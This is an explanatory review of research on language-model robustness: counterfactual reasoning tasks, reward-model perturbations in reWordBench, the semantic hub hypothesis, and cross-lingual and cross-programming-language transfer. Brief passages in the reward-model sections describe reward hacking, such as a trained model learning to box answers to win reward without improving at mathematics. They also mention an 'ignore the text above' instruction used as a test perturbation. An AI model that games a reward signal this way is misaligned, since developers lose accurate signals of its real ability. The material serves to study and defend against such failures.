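People also find unfamiliar rules harder. Wu and colleagues suggested that people can adapt if they have enough time, but they didn't test anyone. Other researchers tested people in a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

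Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, disagreed. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the models the new order, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found much the same in early 2024 and adopted Wu's term "counterfactual task". One of the shuffled alphabets contains these two stretches:

$$\text{k w b f z t} \qquad \text{q a h v g m}$$

If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m" in this alphabet, the last letter has moved two places, from v past g to m, so "k w b f" should become "k w b t".

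To solve this, a model must work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that poor counting was the real obstacle. They let GPT-4 write and run code, and it used code to look up the positions of letters without being told to. Its accuracy rose to about that of the people they tested. People also did worse when letters moved two places instead of one.

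Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. But one of their results supports the counting explanation. On ten problems that involved extending a sequence by two places, GPT-4 got nine wrong, and on those nine it hadn't used code to find the distance.

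Later that year, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested both people and models again, on a larger scale, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On the simplest letter problems, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, and their accuracy hardly varied between alphabets. GPT-4 was right 45% of the time and did much worse with unfamiliar alphabets. It could usually name the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, so it had grasped the basic rule. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly with every alphabet.

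The results of their second test are harder to explain by counting. It used grids of digits with one missing entry, which Webb's group had invented for their original study. The missing entry had always been in the bottom right-hand corner, and Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine grids used to check this. Its accuracy may have dropped because an entry in the last corner is the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to predict. Replacing the digits with other symbols had little effect on either people or the models, so not every change to the test made the models much less accurate.

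These results suggest that people handle small changes to easy problems better than GPT-4 did, but they don't show that GPT-4 couldn't form analogies at all. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for short answers without step-by-step reasoning, and they didn't test models trained specifically to reason.

### Do newer models still have the gap?

AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems. A system can't recite a proof that nobody has written, so the best ones do more than recite. They may still do worse under unfamiliar rules, but that wouldn't show that they only recite, since a good mathematician might also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10.

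The gap persisted in some smaller models with newer training. Developers now often teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two such models on problems whose rules contradict familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models tended to rely on the familiar fact instead of applying the new rule. This is close to what Wu's group described, but both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the result doesn't show whether the leading systems have the same weakness.

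Two-digit sums may also be too easy to reveal a gap in newer models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 on numbers of up to ten digits, and includes multiplication.

### Rewording the input to a reward model

In the MIT press release, Wu hoped the findings would "one day inform the design of future LLMs with improved robustness". The *reWordBench* project, done at Meta, studied robustness in reward models. Researchers often compare these models on RewardBench, a collection of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model should score the better answer higher, and the best ones did so more than 95% of the time.

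Wu and colleagues altered these questions and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. In every pair of solutions to the mathematics problems, the correct one put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under the heading "Answer". Swapping these formats doesn't affect which solution is correct, but it could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, apparently because the model had partly learned to score boxed answers higher.

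Other changes included paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Some were deliberately unfair, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a wrong one. All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy, including the large ones, and in many cases they did worse than guessing. Seven of the ten give each answer a numerical score, and the most accurate of these lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench score may therefore pick the wrong one.

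The danger is greater when developers use a reward model for training. If boxed answers get higher scores, the model being trained can learn to box its answers without getting better at mathematics.

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ with a known score $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised the average of

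$$\left(R(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. The first term penalises a wrong score. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, controls how much that difference counts. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of the new model and of one with standard training, before and after the changes.

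| Type of question | Standard, original | Standard, changed | New, original | New, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On both kinds of chat, the new model lost about half as much accuracy as the standard one. Surprisingly, it also coped better with very different changes, such as an instruction to ignore the text above, even though it had trained only on paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less. But the new model's losses were smaller partly because it was less accurate to begin with, on all four types of original question. On safety questions it was also less accurate after the changes, perhaps because its training data had no examples specifically about safety.

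The new reward model also helped produce better answers. In one test, the team had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. In another, they finetuned the language model on answers chosen this way. Answers obtained with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those from the standard one. The judge was another language model, Llama 3, which had also written the paraphrases used for training, so the new reward model may have learned some of its biases. The team checked that a preference for longer answers didn't explain the result, but they didn't ask people to compare the answers.

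## Do language models use one shared space for different languages and kinds of data?

Language models can often use in one language what they learned in another. For example, the grammar probe was trained on English but also worked to some extent in Swedish and Japanese. One explanation is that a model turns different languages into a common internal form. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models also do this with arithmetic, code, images and sound, and that inputs with the same meaning lie close together in a model's middle layers, whatever their format.

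The name comes from a theory of the brain that Karalyn Patterson and other neuroscientists set out in 2007. In this theory, separate "spoke" regions handle sight, hearing and so on, and a "hub" in the anterior temporal lobe combines their information. Seeing a duck and hearing it quack would lead to the same knowledge about ducks. In a language model, the early layers would act as spokes and the middle layers as the hub, and the last layers would turn the result back into the language or format the output needs. Alternatively, a model could keep a separate region of its internal space for each kind of data.

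### Two claims and how to test them

The first claim is about distance. Let $M(x)$ be the hidden state for an input $x$, let $w$ be a Chinese sentence and $w'$ its English translation, and let $u$ be an unrelated English sentence. If there is a hub, then in the middle layers

$$\text{sim}(M(w), M(w')) > \text{sim}(M(w), M(u))$$

A raw similarity score between the long lists of numbers that represent two sentences in a model is hard to interpret, so Wu and colleagues tested whether translations were closer to each other than mismatched sentences were. They measured similarity by the angle between the lists, using 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs and four models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mixture of languages. In all four, translations were closer than mismatched sentences, most clearly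 in the middle layers.

The second claim is that the hub lies closer to the words of the model's dominant language, the one most common in its training data. For example, a model trained mostly on English might be given the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", where the next word could be "write". Its hidden state in the middle layers should be closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese word, 写, even though the model is about to produce Chinese.

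To test this, they used the logit lens, a method that a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model stores a list of numbers $o_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. At the last layer, it compares the hidden state with each of these lists to get the probability of the next token. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{\exp(o_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{j} \exp(o_j \cdot h)}$$

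The bottom half is the same for every token, so the second claim comes down to whether "write" gets a higher probability than 写.

Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages, each cut off where the next token was a whole Chinese word with an English translation. In the early layers, neither the Chinese word nor its translation was more likely than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English word was more likely, after which the Chinese word overtook it. A broader test used 10,000 sentences to estimate which language the hidden states were closest to. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern, with the hidden states for English text becoming closer to Chinese partway through. BLOOM had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. But BLOOM had passed the first test, so a model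 can have a shared space without a dominant language.

The results for other kinds of data were similar but less uniform. The representation of "5+3" was close to that of "five plus three" and, to a lesser degree, to that of "two plus six", which has the same value. But when Llama-3 was about to write a number, the English word and the numeral were about equally likely until layer 25. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and", which an English speaker might say there, over the item that actually came next.

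For images and sound, the team mostly tested the first claim, since the models had no image or audio tokens to compare with English words. Pictures were closer to their own captions than to other captions, and sound clips were closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels. When the model LLaVA processed images of a single colour, the nearest token in its whole vocabulary was the name of that colour up to about 20% of the time, which is far above chance.

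Shared words could explain some of these matches. To control for this, the team compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation for who did what. They also swapped the two names in the notation to make a second version with the same words but the wrong meaning. In most models, the sentence's representation was still closer to that of the correct version, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

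### Changing the hidden states

Similar hidden states could be a by-product of training with no effect on the output. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues altered the hidden states using English words and checked whether the output changed as expected. In one experiment, they took the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 and added the difference to the hidden state $h$ at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text:

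$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{Good}} - h_{\text{Bad}})$$

They set $c$, the strength of the push, to 5. The continuation should become more positive, or more negative if they reverse the subtraction. English words generally worked about as well as words in the text's own language, and the output usually stayed fluent. In one test of making Spanish text more negative with Llama-2, English words lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while Spanish words left it almost unchanged at 0.143.

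In a more striking arithmetic experiment, the team gave a model "4=1+", which it normally completes with 3. They pushed the hidden state from "three" towards "two", and at the best strength the model wrote "4=1+2+1", as intended, in more than 90% of cases. It made up the difference by adding 1, which is hard to explain if the push only made one word more likely.

The other interventions also worked much of the time:

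| Data | What the team changed, using English words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Python's `range(end)` to `range(0, end)` | Up to 67% of 159 cases |
| Images | One of two colours in a picture | Over 80% of 48 cases at the best layer |
| Sound | The animal heard in a clip | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted as intended |

In the image test, the model also had to name the other colour correctly, so it couldn't succeed by just repeating the inserted word. These experiments are good evidence that later layers can use information supplied in English while the model processes another language or kind of data. They are weaker evidence about how a model works without intervention, because a strong intervention can produce hidden states that would not normally occur.

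### Does a model "think in English"?

The MIT press release *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) says an English-dominant model "thinks" about Chinese text in English. This could mean that the model translates the text into English and reasons about the translation. It could also mean that the model uses concepts that belong to no language but lie near English words because English dominated its training. The paper's wording is closer to the second meaning, since it describes English as a "scaffold" that lets researchers partly interpret the shared space.

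The logit lens can't easily distinguish the two, since its output is always a token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) explains that the lens can also give poorly calibrated probabilities, especially in early layers, because training does not prepare the middle layers for the output step. The method could also be biased towards whichever language a model was trained most to produce. That would also explain why Baichuan-2 favoured Chinese, a result that rules out a bias towards English as such.

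He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found a strong reason for caution when interpreting fitted lenses, which transform a hidden state in a way learned from sample text before converting it to tokens. They fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 ("London"). In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

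Wu's plain logit lens uses no sample text, so this problem doesn't apply to it directly. But using no transformation is also a choice, and a different choice might give a different language. He and colleagues also broke down each lens's top score into components that many tokens share. At the layer of the London example, the largest component was the same in both lenses for 75% of prompts. This supports the idea of a shared space of meanings but undermines the idea that its language is English.

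English does play a role in results from other methods and models, but that role varies. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Both methods suggested that the middle layers default to English and the Latin script. When the target was Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, the probability of common English words such as "the" rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. However, the source language in these examples was English, which may have made English more prominent.

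Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also found English words when Llama-3.1-70B continued the Dutch for "They grow their own". They found less of this in Aya-23-35B, a more multilingual model, than in Gemma-2-27b. This agrees with Wu's BLOOM result. English seems to be prominent because of the training data, not because a shared space requires it.

### Shared, but not free of language

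Critics also question whether languages share one space. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, compared 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the hidden states for each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. In the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A classifier could tell about 200 languages apart at every layer, scoring between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1.

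This rules out a hub that discards the input language, at least in this small model, but Wu's first claim doesn't require one. Wu tests whether a Chinese sentence is closer to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence, but doesn't compare the translation with an unrelated Chinese sentence. A Chinese sentence could therefore pass the test even if it were closer to every other Chinese sentence than to its translation. Martins and Dunn accept that the middle layers may also contain concepts that don't depend on language.

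*LASA* (2026), a paper on making models safer across languages, reports stronger sharing. In the models it covers, sentences group more by meaning than by language in a middle layer, but by language in the early and late layers. This conflicts with what Martins and Dunn found, perhaps because the teams used different models or different ways of turning a sentence into a single list of numbers. Martins and Dunn averaged over all the tokens, which may preserve more traces of the individual words.

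Some languages also seem to share more than others. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the parts of the hidden states that control three kinds of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and tested their effects in other languages. Across fifteen languages and four models, the same mechanisms worked in several languages and transferred better between similar languages.

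Wu told MIT that languages share much common-sense and factual knowledge, and that a model "doesn't need to duplicate that knowledge across languages". But some knowledge is specific to a culture, and Wu asked how models could share as much as possible "but also allow languages to have some language-specific processing mechanisms". Wu called models "big black boxes" and hoped the work would be an early step towards controlling them better.

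The paper gives reasons to worry about too much sharing. A model that relies on English might carry over biases from English text. English number words may also be a poor basis for arithmetic because languages build numbers so differently. For example, the Danish word for 92, "tooghalvfems", literally means $2 + (5 - 0.5) \times 20$.

### How far does the brain comparison go?

Wu and colleagues collected no brain data. They base their comparison on a similar division of labour and on the argument that brains and models both have limited resources, so both gain from storing shared knowledge once. But the brain's hub is a region with its own connections to the senses, whereas a model's hub is a stage that every input passes through, and it often lies closest to English text.

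Comparisons of models with brain recordings partly support the idea of a shared space. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that the match between models and brains carries over from one language to another, but it is "far from perfect" and weaker between less similar language families. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes disabling parts of models to see how their match with the brain changed. The results suggested that the models have a large shared core and some parts specialised for particular languages.

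Neither result shows that a model's layers correspond to spokes and a hub, and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) gives evidence that they do not. The pattern of matches across brain regions was nearly the same in all twelve layers of mBERT, an older multilingual model, and the middle layers did not stand out. The brain theory is a useful source of ideas, but so far it explains little about how models work.

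### A reward model in another language

If models share what they learn between languages, developers should be able to train a skill in one language and use it in another. This is called zero-shot transfer when the model gets no training on the task in the second language. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, published before the hub paper, Wu and colleagues tried it with reward models, which are trained on people's ratings of answers. These ratings are expensive to collect, and most languages have few or none.

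The team trained reward models on ratings in one language and used them to improve a language model that wrote in another, either by picking the highest-scoring of many answers or by reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared the results with the same language model's output without the reward model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judges preferred the summaries produced with the reward model, where 50 means no improvement.

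| Language of the reward model | English, best answer picked | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best answer picked | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

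In open-ended conversation, a Spanish reward model improved English answers in 71.4% of comparisons, but an English one improved Spanish answers in only 52.0%. All 22 pairings of different languages scored above 50%, though three were so close to 50% that chance could explain them.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained on another language often did better than one trained on the same language. Each human figure rests on only 100 or 250 comparisons, too few to establish this alone, but PaLM 2's judgments of many more summaries showed the same tendency. With reinforcement learning, Spanish summaries won 65.2% of the time using the Vietnamese reward model and 56.8% using the Spanish one.

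Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model is harder to exploit when it was trained in a different language from the one it judges. If a Spanish reward model gives undeserved points for certain Spanish words, a language model that writes Spanish can learn to use those words, but one that writes English can't. In support, they found that word counts alone predicted reward scores better when the reward model judged its own language, though the difference was tiny.

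This study supports a shared space only indirectly, because the team did not examine hidden states. Similarity between languages did not predict which pairs would work well, unlike in the later research on grammar. All six languages have plenty of text available, and the approach may work less well for languages with less text or for questions where a good answer depends on culture.

### The same program in eight languages

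Skills turned out to be harder to transfer between programming languages than between human languages. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 to solve competition problems in one programming language. Its performance in Go, PHP and Ruby improved little and sometimes got worse. They think this is because ordinary text contains many translations and discussions of the same topics in different languages, while programmers rarely write the same program in more than one language.

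They therefore created the missing translations. A larger model translated Python solutions to 3,111 problems into seven other languages: C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua. The team kept only the programs that passed the problems' tests. Before reinforcement learning, they finetuned Llama-3.1 on one of three mixtures, each with about 142,000 programs and the same general material:

- One language: every program is in the language used later for reinforcement learning.
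- Eight languages, not parallel: the programs are spread over eight languages, but each problem appears in only one of them.
- Eight languages, parallel: every problem appears in all eight.

The important comparison is between the parallel and non-parallel mixtures, because it separates the effect of matching programs from the effect of variety. Go, PHP and Ruby were in none of the mixtures. After reinforcement learning in C++, the model with the non-parallel mixture wrote better programs in these three languages than the one-language model, and the model with the parallel mixture did best. When the team used Python for reinforcement learning and tested the other languages in the mixture, the parallel version did better on average than models trained directly on the test language. In Python itself, the parallel and non-parallel versions performed about equally, solving 12.4% and 12.5% of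 problems on the first attempt.

Wu and colleagues concede that for writing code, this kind of transfer is mainly of scientific interest. The problems are in English and the tests check only a program's output, so a developer who wants better Go programs can ask for Go during training. The researchers therefore added a second task, judging whether a given program is correct, where the training examples do depend on the programming language. The results on this task were broadly similar.

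To see why the parallel mixture helped, they took 312 programs for new problems, translated them into Go, PHP and Ruby, and compared the hidden states. If $r_i$ is the hidden state for program $i$, averaged over its tokens, the test was whether a Go program was closer to its own PHP translation than to any other PHP program:

$$\cos(r_i^{\text{Go}}, r_i^{\text{PHP}}) > \max_{j \neq i} \cos(r_i^{\text{Go}}, r_j^{\text{PHP}})$$

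This test is stricter than the one in the hub paper, which used the average similarity of mismatched pairs as its baseline. The parallel version passed most often and the one-language version least often, and the matches were best in the middle layers. So the training that improved transfer also made the shared space more pronounced. Wu and colleagues suggest that the change in the shared space helped improve transfer, but unlike in the hub paper, they didn't alter the hidden states to check. They also used only 8-billion-parameter models without special training in reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether today's leading systems have the same difficulty.
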